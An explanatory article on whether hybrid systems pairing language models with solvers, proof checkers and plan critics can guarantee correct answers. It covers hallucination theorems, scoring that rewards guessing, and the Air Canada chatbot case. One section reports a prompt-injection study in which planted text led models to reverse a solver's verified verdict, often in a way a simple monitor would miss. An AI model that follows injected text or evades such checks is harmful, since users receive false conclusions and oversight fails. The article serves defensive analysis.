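# Can hybrid reasoning systems guarantee that a language model's answers are correct?

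## What would it mean to guarantee an answer?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and it composes an answer by predicting one token after another. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. The prediction process does not include checking finished sentences against the facts. A hybrid reasoning system adds a second component to make up for that, such as a logic solver, a proof checker, a document search or a statistical filter. Vendors advertise some of these combinations as mathematically assured, which can be accurate, but the assurance often covers less than a customer would expect.

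### Why a fluent answer can be false

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false or unsupported statement from a language model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes staff asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the researcher Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. Models learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a simplified setting, that the hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a model that has had only its first round of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong,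 even if the training text contains no errors. Models have little trouble with the capitals of countries, because those appear many times.

Later training reduces these errors, but the usual way of scoring models counteracts this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Declining to answer, or to give a verdict, is called *abstention*. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions show how much abstention matters. The o4-mini model abstained on 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model abstained on 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate across all the questions, about a quarter of the answers it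 gave were right, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Whether a system should abstain depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75 per cent for a penalty of three points. A program that always abstained would never give a false answer, so a promise of "no false answers" means little without knowing how often the system answers.

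### What solvers and proof assistants do

Logic offers a different approach to correctness, based on what follows from what. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* also describes this as the absence of a counterexample, which would be a case with true premises and an untrue conclusion. Entailment does not require the premises to be true. In an example paraphrased from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, the false premises that every toaster is made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time machine entail that every toaster is a time machine.

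A *solver* is a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together. Suppose an airline grants a reduced bereavement fare only to people who apply before their travel is over, and a passenger who has already flown home asks whether it is too late. The premises are "if the passenger is eligible, the application came before the end of travel" and "the application did not come before the end of travel". To test whether they entail "the passenger is not eligible", one adds the opposite, "the passenger is eligible", and runs the solver on all three. An assignment of true and false that satisfied all three would be a counterexample, but none exists, so the conclusion follows. Repeating the test for the opposite conclusion allows for the three verdicts that *Prove What You Can* (2026) lists for such problems: the claim follows, its negation follows, or the evidence is insufficient.

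An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles arithmetic and other types of data, so it can work with a rule such as "within 90 days of the date of the ticket". The search may take a very long time on hard problems, and a solver can stop without a result.

A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs that a machine then checks. Unlike a solver, which does its own searching, it usually relies on a person or, increasingly, a language model to supply the proof. In Lean, a leading proof assistant, a small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file and its imports. The kernel runs the same check regardless of who wrote the proof or how reliable they are.

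Hybrid systems connect these tools to ordinary language, typically in the stages that *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) sets out. First, a language model translates the question, and often the rules as well, into a formal language. This step is called *autoformalization*, and a translation is *faithful* if the formula means the same as the original sentence. Next, a solver or proof checker determines the result. Finally, the system translates the result back into ordinary language or returns it unchanged. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes this approach for legal questions, where the model extracts the facts and the solver applies the rules. It also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the language model works out the answer and the symbolic part feeds, monitors or guards it.

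### The form of a guarantee

A *formal guarantee* is a proved statement of the form "if assumptions *A* hold, output *y* has property *P*." Anyone offered a guarantee can ask what *A*, *y* and *P* are. The *specification* is the precise statement of *P* that the system checks the output against.

The central guarantee for a checker is *soundness*, which means that everything it approves has the property it checks for. *Completeness* means that it approves everything that has the property. Either is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Philosophers also call a single argument "sound" when its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true, and a buyer who hears of a "sound" checker may well take the word in this stronger sense. But a sound checker of entailment would approve the toaster argument, because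 it tests only whether the conclusion follows.

When a checker uses randomness, the definitions allow a small chance of error. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that must prove its answers to a verifier, a fairly simple program written by hand, through a series of questions and replies. Soundness requires that for every question and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, no matter which system is replying or how much computing power it has. Completeness requires that some honest prover can always get the right answer accepted. Both conditions are properties of the verifier, so the guarantee doesn't require anyone to trust the model.

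A checker often produces a *certificate*, a record that lets an independent program recheck the verdict. For the fare question, it could be the short derivation of the contradiction. A reader with a certificate doesn't have to trust the solver that found it, but always has to trust something. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself check. According to Lean's reference manual, a user has to trust that the formal theorem matches its intended meaning, that the people who wrote the imported libraries were honest and ran the check, and that nobody has slipped in an unsound axiom. The trusted base can also include physical devices. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, says that devices able to write to memory directly must be absent or well behaved,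 since such a device could overwrite the kernel.

The assumptions behind a guarantee are harder to establish when the system handles ordinary language. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a system that controls which of a model's proposals may enter a store of premises. Its theorem states that every conclusion the system returns follows from recorded premises and active rules, and that each stored premise has a source record that anyone can recheck. The theorem assumes that both the program checking the inferences and the program checking premises against the source text are sound. The second assumption has not been established for ordinary language. The paper reasonably measures the remaining risk by experiment instead, but this means that confidence in the theorem's conclusion depends on experimental evidence, even though the proof is exact.

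### One refund question, four claims

The choice of *P* matters as much as the assumptions. The bereavement fare example comes from a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided as a small claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's webpage on bereavement travel ruled out requests after completed travel. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot, so it may not have been a language model.) The chatbot should presumably have answered, "No, you cannot apply after you have travelled." Someone might want that answer guaranteed to have any of the following four properties.

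*It follows from the policy.* A solver can prove this using the webpage's text as premises, but somebody first has to decide what the words cover. Moffatt had separate tickets for the outbound flight on 12 November and the return flight on 18 November, and applied on the 17th. Whether "travel" was over by then depends on whether the word refers to the ticket or the whole trip, and no solver can determine that from the formula.

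*A document supports it.* An answer has *grounding* if the supplied documents support it, whether or not those documents are true. The webpage supports "no", but if the airline's files had also included an outdated help page with the chatbot's 90-day rule, they would have supported "yes" as well. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) acknowledges that his framework cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently and a corrupted document collection supports. An answer can also cite a document that does not support it. The chatbot's reply to Moffatt linked to the page that contradicted it.

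*It is true.* A true answer matches the world. Air Canada's employees told Moffatt that the airline did not permit retroactive applications, so "no" was a true description of its practice. That does not establish whether the contract backed the practice. The airline invoked its tariff, which contains the contractual terms, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

An answer can be *right* in the sense that it tells the customer what the airline ought to do. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The policy on the webpage had not changed, and a proof that "no" followed from it would have been valid, but the airline still owed the money because of what its chatbot had told the customer. This was a legal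 finding, so it leaves open what the decent thing to do would have been.

Koomullil similarly distinguishes checking that an output meets a stated specification from establishing that the output is correct about the world. He attempts only the first, because the second would need a formal description of the world. For instance, his framework might prove that, given a language model's judgements about which passages support which claims, the weighted coverage of the claims in an answer is exactly 82.3 per cent. The judgements could still be wrong, because the proof covers only the arithmetic.

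### This answer, many answers, or a test score

Even with *P* settled, "99.9 per cent reliable" can mean different things. Most often, it is the system's average score on a fixed set of test questions. A bound on the error rate is a stronger claim, because it limits, with stated confidence, how often the system will err on new questions of the same kind. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) works through the case of an auditor who samples 10,000 examples and accepts the model if its measured error is low enough. For a target error rate of 1 per cent, acceptance would show that the true rate is at most 5 per cent, with a chance of at most one in a thousand that the procedure misleads. Narrowing the margin between the target and the bound from four percentage points to two takes 40,000 examples. The guarantee requires a random sample from the same mix of questions that the model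 will receive in use.

A user cannot learn from either figure whether the answer on the screen is correct. Suppose a system is always wrong about bereavement fares and right about everything else, and one question in a thousand concerns bereavement fares. Its average accuracy is 99.9 per cent, but its accuracy on Moffatt's question is zero. The average doesn't show which kind of question a user has asked, and the wrong answers look like the rest. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call this the aggregate-instance gap. Someone who knows nothing else about a question can reasonably be 99.9 per cent confident in the answer, so long as the question resembles those in the test. Accuracy can fall sharply when it does not. Kong and colleagues cite SATNet, a neural network that solved 98.3 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles in its usual test but 3.2 per cent of a set that mostly had fewer digits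 filled in at the start.

Finding a Sudoku solution may take a long search, but checking a finished grid is quick, and the check shows whether that grid is correct even if the solver is unreliable. Unlike the test score or the bound, a proof that a particular answer is correct does not depend on how often the system is right.

Scores for systems that abstain can blur the distinction between a guarantee and a high average. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a verifier for informal reasoning, reports *coverage*, the share of problems on which the system certifies an answer, and *precision*, the share of approved answers that deserved approval. Suppose a checker approves 80 answers out of 200 and 76 of those are right. Coverage is 40 per cent and precision is 95 per cent. If 44 of the 120 rejected answers were also right, *recall*, the share of correct answers that the system approves, is 76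 out of 120, or 63 per cent. The checker's approval is informative, since an approved answer is much more likely to be right than a rejected one. But 95 per cent is still an average over the approved answers, four of which are wrong.

Amit and colleagues make both kinds of claim. Their verifier is sound for every question, including the one a user in a high-risk setting asks. The rate at which the model proves its answers is an average over questions. If the verifier accepts a share β of the time, at least a share β − *s* of all the model's answers are correct. A user learns whether the model can prove its answer to her question only when the verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, she can try again or look for a better model.

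## Does theory rule out a language model that never states falsehoods?

Several theorems that people cite as a reason not to expect guarantees still allow for a language model that never states a falsehood, because a model can decline to answer. The titles of the papers suggest that hallucination is inevitable, but the theorems instead limit how many questions such a model could answer. They also help explain why models trained and graded in the usual way make things up.

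### The diagonal argument

The best-known result is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Because truth is hard to define in the real world, the paper uses a simplified world where every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a truth function *f*. It defines a language model as any program that always finishes and returns some text. The model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its answer to at least one question differs from *f*'s.

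The proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of every model that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, which according to Xu and colleagues includes every existing language model. Each model appears many times, once for its state after no training examples, once for its state after one example, and so on. Questions are finite strings of text, so they can be numbered too. The proof then defines the correct answer to question *i* as one that none of the first *i* models on the list gives. The correct answer to question 1 therefore differs from model 1's answer, and the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2.

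In a small example, all the answers are whole numbers, and the correct answer is always the smallest positive number the rule allows.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Truth | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Each model on the list is wrong about every question from its own number onwards, so it is wrong infinitely often, even though model 2 happens to be right about question 1 and model 3 about question 2. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained version is already on the list under another number.

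In this construction, the truth is chosen after the models, specifically to contradict them, which is not how airline policies come about. The *f* in this proof is also computable, so some program that isn't on the list answers every question in that world correctly. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to any single model by constructing an *f* for that model alone, but a different model could be perfect under the same *f*. They have ruled out a training procedure that would succeed whatever the truth turned out to be, which is a much weaker conclusion than their title suggests. Someone could in principle construct such an *f* for a real model and test the model on it, but the theorem doesn't show how often that model errs on questions people actually ask.

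The proof also requires the model to answer every question. "I don't know" is another string in the table, and since only one string is correct for each question, the construction can ensure that "I don't know" counts as an error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers would not hallucinate.

They also consider their general theorem "inapplicable" to models that draw on external knowledge and symbolic reasoning, because these systems learn about *f* from something other than training examples. This exemption depends on the added component containing real information about the truth. A hybrid system is still a program, so if its databases and rules are fixed before anyone chooses *f*, the same construction produces an *f* that the system gets wrong.

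### Errors that are infinitely many but rare

A language model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and counts the tosses. Infinitely many possible counts are above 20, but their combined probability is less than one in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this distinction to reply to Xu and colleagues. They first strengthen the negative result by proving that some single assignment of acceptable answers makes every possible language model err infinitely often. They then prove that, for any such assignment and any mix of questions, enough training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. This second result assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the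 training questions are an independent random sample from the same mix that users will ask.

The proof relies on a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty string for anything new. With enough data, it will have stored almost every question a user asks. Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest using this program, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 characters. They also show that no other method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works.

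Their theorem is a good reason not to blame the diagonal argument for today's models' errors. It gives much less assurance that a model's answers are correct, because nobody has training data of the quality or quantity it assumes. Even with such data, the bound would hold only on average across questions. Suzuki and colleagues point out that information theory routinely treats very unlikely errors as negligible, though they accept that this may depend on the application. Such errors would matter in medicine, for example, where a wrong drug dose could kill someone.

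### Why true training text can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues consider a more realistic case, in which the training text is free of errors but limited in quantity. Their idea is to compare producing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. Let *E* be the set of plausible errors and |*E*| their number. A statement gets the mark "valid" if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "error" otherwise. They prove that

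generation error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *V* is the set of valid statements. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, *δ*, measures *calibration*, which here means how well the model's probabilities match the training text overall. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks as valid and their total probability in the source of the training text.

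The factor of two comes from comparing a mistake's share of the quiz with how often the model makes it when generating text. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, and the model marks it as valid only if it generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that share. The remaining quiz mistakes are valid statements that the model marks as errors. A calibrated model gives statements below that threshold about as much total probability as the training source does, but valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of it. The rest must go to false ones. So if a perfectly calibrated model gets 10 per cent of a birthday quiz wrong, at least about 19.5 per cent of the birthdays it generates will be false.

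Some quiz errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, probably in part because models process text in tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can therefore avoid this kind of error, but they can't work out a birthday that was never in the training text.

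In any sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear just once, many others probably don't appear at all. This is the reasoning behind the rough bound given earlier, the share of training facts seen once. The exact bound is that share minus *δ* and two corrections, which are 2/364 for birthdays and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With a hundred million examples, 20 per cent of them seen once, and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that does only slightly worse than the bound, so the bound can't be improved much.

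The bound depends on calibration. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is very badly calibrated, because its output doesn't resemble its training text. The first round of training pushes the calibration error *δ* towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Later training doesn't have to keep *δ* small, so OpenAI describes hallucinations as inevitable only for *base models*, which have had just the first round.

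### How grading rewards guessing

These errors persist, even though later training could remove them, partly because of the right-or-wrong grading described earlier. Under that grading, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Adding a document search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing useful.

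Kalai and colleagues would instead have graders choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the earlier example. (OpenAI's 2025 version misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right then expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70 per cent likely to be right expects to lose 0.2. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9.

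Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. To see what difference that makes, they put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models in February 2026, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, however, it raised the same model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had always abstained, even though the questions stated the scoring rule.

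Models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), measures a model's hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. The lowest rate on the early-September leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1 per cent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

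These hallucination rates differ from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each get 60 per cent of all the questions right, but one has a hallucination rate of 92 per cent and the other 51 per cent. About 38 per cent of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 25 per cent of the second's.

The range of 1 to 92 per cent suggests that mathematics does not dictate the rate. A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge, though, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Even the most accurate model on the September leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67 per cent of the questions correctly.

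### Conflicting demands on an answer

Another kind of impossibility result concerns what people want from an answer besides truth. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) lists four requirements. A model should report its knowledge truthfully, express no more confidence than that knowledge supports, use all its relevant knowledge, and give the best answer that this knowledge allows.

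His example is a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but no information about how they ended. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15 per cent, which would satisfy the user but be a fabrication. It could answer only "I don't know the outcome", which would be true but leave out relevant information. Or it could answer "The countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but I don't know the result", which is true and uses all the information the model has, though some users would find it unsatisfying.

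Karpowicz proves that the four requirements conflict under certain conditions. In his most abstract version, he models the parts of a language model as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. A theorem about auctions and similar mechanisms shows that the requirements can't all hold when the bidders compete to assert a fact that they all have. In a version closer to real models, each part gives probabilities for the next token. If the parts give different probabilities to the token that actually occurs, combining their forecasts produces more confidence than they justify separately. He finds a similar excess inside the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, but the size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into parts.

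Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean the excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer. He says explicitly that he hasn't proved that outputs must be false or that every question causes the conflict. His result therefore doesn't rule out a model that makes only true statements, so long as users accept that some answers will be less complete or decisive than they would like.

He also argues that, in the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that its answer is true. An outside program can sometimes check whether given evidence supports the answer, and he proves conditions under which this check is computable. An answer that passes is grounded in that evidence but may still be false.

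### How much can a model answer without error?

OpenAI's 2025 paper points out that "a non-hallucinating model could be easily created" from a question-answer database and a calculator. The database would hold the answers to a limited list of questions, for example the one asking for gold's chemical symbol, while the calculator would work out properly written sums such as 3 + 8. The model would answer "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct and the calculator works, everything the model asserts is true.

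The diagonal argument does not apply to this model because abstaining no longer counts as an error, and the bound of Kalai and colleagues does not apply because the model is badly calibrated. Rote Memorizer is nearly the same. If its empty string counts as abstention and its training data contain no errors, it never hallucinates, even with little data, but it answers few questions.

Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that, in some subjects, extending the database and the calculator can never enable the model to answer every question that has an answer. He considers programs that always finish and answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". In any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, some statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. No such program, whether neural, symbolic or hybrid, can answer "yes" to every provable statement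 and "no" to every refutable one, even if it is allowed to give any of the three answers to the rest.

A similar puzzle about computer programs shows why. Suppose a predictor always finishes, outputs "yes" for every program that prints "yes" and stops, and outputs "no" for every program that prints "no" and stops. It may abstain on all other programs. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code, prints "no" if the predictor outputs "yes", and prints "yes" otherwise. This program always prints "yes" or "no" and stops, so the predictor must output the word it prints. But the program never prints the word the predictor outputs, so no such predictor can exist.

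Imamura presents this as an application of classical theorems rather than new mathematics. It is a worst-case result, and abstaining on a few contrived programs might not harm a user. It also does not apply to many useful subjects. A problem is *decidable* if some program correctly answers every instance of it, and the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is decidable. The bereavement fare question is also decidable once someone has translated it into a few true-or-false propositions, because a solver can try every combination. Decidable problems can still take too long to solve. Xu and colleagues note that the time needed for arithmetic with addition alone can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

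### Finding a proof and checking one

An *undecidable* problem is one that no program answers correctly in every instance. Whether given premises entail a given conclusion is undecidable in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Proof checkers are still possible because checking a given proof is an easier task. A formal proof is a finite list of steps. The checker compares each step with a fixed set of rules and stops at the end of the list, without having to determine whether some other proof exists.

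A program could search for a proof or refutation of a statement by trying every possible proof in order of length. It will eventually find one if one exists, and otherwise it will run forever. Because of undecidability, there is no general way to tell in advance which will happen. In practice, someone sets a time limit, and the system abstains when time runs out. A language model may find proofs much faster than a blind search, but it can also miss a proof that exists or propose one that is wrong. A sound checker rejects wrong proofs, but rejecting a proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

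As with Sudoku, finding an answer can be much harder than checking one, even when a problem is decidable. For example, Xu and colleagues expect language models to hallucinate when asked whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. As far as anyone knows, answering this can take an impractically long time for long lists. But if a model claims that some of 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 add up to 112 and offers 23, 31 and 58, anyone can add them up. A claim that no selection works is harder to verify, because no single selection can prove it, and for long lists nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short.

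## How do hybrid systems check an answer, and what does each design prove?

A sound checker's approval covers only what it examined, so what a hybrid system proves depends on which part of the work is checked. In the four main designs, the language model can translate the question for a solver, propose answers for a checker to accept or reject, supply facts to a logical reasoner, or answer as usual while other software tests its inputs and outputs.

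### Translating the question for a solver

*SatLM* (2023) describes an early system in which the model only translates. The prompt contains a few worked translations and a new problem. The model writes the conditions that a solution must meet, and the solver Z3 searches for one. The formulas look like Python code, with the original sentences beside them as comments. The developers found that this made the translations more accurate. Two other systems from 2023 have much the same structure, as Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. Logic-LM translates a problem, runs a solver and interprets the result for the user. LINC translates premises and a conclusion into first-order logic and passes them to a theorem prover.

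Newer systems use the solver's output to correct the translation. In *VERUS-LM* (2025), the model receives an error message when a formula breaks the grammar of the formal language, and an explanation when the translated rules contradict one another. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), Ganguly, Chen and colleagues trained models to write a program for Z3, read the result, repair the program and state an answer. Training reduced the average number of solver calls from 4.10 to 2.52.

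A mistranslation can remain after all of these repairs. Moffatt applied for the bereavement fare between his outbound and return flights. If a model had written "before the start of travel" where the policy meant "before the end of travel", the formulas would have been grammatical and consistent, and the solver would have proved him ineligible even if "travel" covered the whole trip. The design therefore guarantees that the conclusion follows from the rules, provided that the formulas mean what the question and the rules mean and that the solver is correct. Standard theorem provers can't check whether a formula captures a sentence's meaning, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026).

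A solver can also check an answer that a model has already written. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) splits the answer into separate claims, translates them into first-order logic and uses an SMT solver to check whether they are consistent. If they conflict, the system identifies a minimal set of claims to correct, and the model revises those. Claims that depend on common sense go to a panel of language models instead. On a range of reasoning tests, this method improved the performance of the open model GPT-OSS-120B by 18.7 per cent on average compared with a single attempt. But an approved answer may combine claims that the solver has checked, which depend on an accurate translation, with claims supported only by the agreement of several models, which may share a mistake.

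### From the verdict to the reported answer

Even a correct verdict has to reach the user intact. Huang and Deng set out the whole process for yes-or-no questions:

question *q* → formula *φ* → verdict *v* with certificate *c* → reported answer *a*

The language model writes *φ*. The solver returns "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" with a certificate, which a separate program checks. Finally, the model puts the result into words. In the fare example, the verdict "unsatisfiable" means that the passenger is not eligible. Huang and Deng write *ρ*(*v*) for the conclusion that a verdict *v* stands for, and define three conditions.

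- *Faithful translation:* *φ* has the same verdict as *φ*\*, the formula that correctly expresses the question.
- *Correct verdict:* *v* is the true verdict on *φ*.
- *Faithful reporting:* the conclusion in *a* is *ρ*(*v*).

Together these conditions suffice for a correct answer. Faithful reporting means that the user reads *ρ*(*v*). Since the verdict is correct, *v* is the true verdict on *φ*, and since the translation is faithful, it is also the true verdict on *φ*\*. Because *φ*\* expresses the question, *ρ*(*v*) is the right answer. The conditions are not all necessary, because when only two answers are possible, a mistranslation that reverses the verdict and a report that reverses it again still give the user the right answer. The translation condition also doesn't require *φ* to mean the same as *φ*\*, since a wrong formula can have the right verdict by luck.

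If translation fails on 5 per cent of questions, reporting fails on 2 per cent and the certificate check excludes wrong verdicts, at least 93 per cent of the answers are correct, since in the worst case the two kinds of failure affect different questions. The certificate does not make translation or reporting more reliable. According to Huang and Deng, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM were evaluated on the accuracy of their final answers, and the remaining errors were assumed to come from translation.

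Huang and Deng tested the reporting step by itself by giving five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, a formula and its verified verdict and having them report the result. Without any misleading text, four of the models made no errors and the fifth reversed the verdict in 4 of its 240 answers. When the researchers added text of the kind an attacker could plant in a retrieved document, the models reversed the verdict in 61 per cent of 480 trials, with rates from 28 per cent for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91 per cent for gpt-oss-20B. This kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, works because a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions.

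In 57 per cent of the reversed answers, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compared only the repeated verdict with the original would pass all of these. A prompt warning the models that the added text was untrusted reduced the reversal rate from 61 to 14 per cent, but roughly half of the remaining reversals would still pass such a monitor. When the attacker anticipated the warning, the reversal rate rose again, to as much as 43 per cent.

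Having an ordinary program compute *ρ*(*v*) from the verified verdict and display it as the conclusion eliminates reversals, because no text that the model reads can then change the conclusion. Huang and Deng also prove that a monitor can catch every reversal without false alarms only if *ρ*(*v*) is computable, in which case the system could display it instead. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses the solver's result directly once the translation runs and passes checks of its coverage.

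This remedy works only for conclusions that the verdict determines, such as "Not eligible". The verdict doesn't determine a friendly explanation of the fare rules, so if a model writes one beside the computed conclusion, it remains unchecked. The experiments also held the translation fixed. If a model translated planted text into a false premise, the solver would apply valid logic to it and the program would display the wrong conclusion. The 61 per cent figure comes from small models reporting on artificial formulas, so it is a poor guide to how often leading models would fail, but the case for computing the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

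### Letting a checker accept or reject proposals

Solvers need a complete formal statement of the problem and may take too long to search for an answer. The second design has the model guess a whole answer, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to planning, where an answer is a sequence of actions, such as a robot arm's moves to rearrange a stack of blocks.

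In the LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, including whether each action is possible at that point in the plan and whether the plan stays within its budget. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, assess qualities such as style. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts a plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts. If the hard critics are sound, so is the system. Its completeness depends on whether the model ever proposes a suitable plan.

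Results from that period show that these two properties are separate. With feedback from an automatic plan checker called VAL, a language model solved 82 per cent of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, the model solved only about 10 per cent. These scores are now out of date, but any plan returned in the disguised version had passed the same check as the others. A weaker model would solve fewer problems, but the plans the checker accepted would be just as reliable.

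A system loses this protection if the model checks its own work. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its results got worse when it criticised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

An accepted plan is correct according to the formal description of the actions. A language model may help write that description, and Kambhampati and colleagues want human experts to review it. If the description omits that one block is too heavy to lift, a plan that moves the block will pass. The description is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the critics.

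The same approach has spread to software. To prove something about a loop in a program, a verifier usually needs an *invariant*, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes VeriBMC, which first looks for invariants with symbolic methods that take little computation and calls a language model only for the remaining cases. A verifier called ESBMC checks every candidate from either source, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof if ESBMC is sound. *interwhen* describes a system that checks work in progress by having the model write its reasoning in a format from which a program can extract and test partial solutions. Its developers claim complete soundness "with respect to full verifier", a necessary qualification because the result can be no better than the verifier.

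### The Sudoku argument

Kong and colleagues argue that designers should prefer symbolic checks to learning alone when someone can specify hard constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and breaking a constraint has serious consequences. They use Sudoku to make the case because an experimenter can vary the number of clues while keeping the rules the same.

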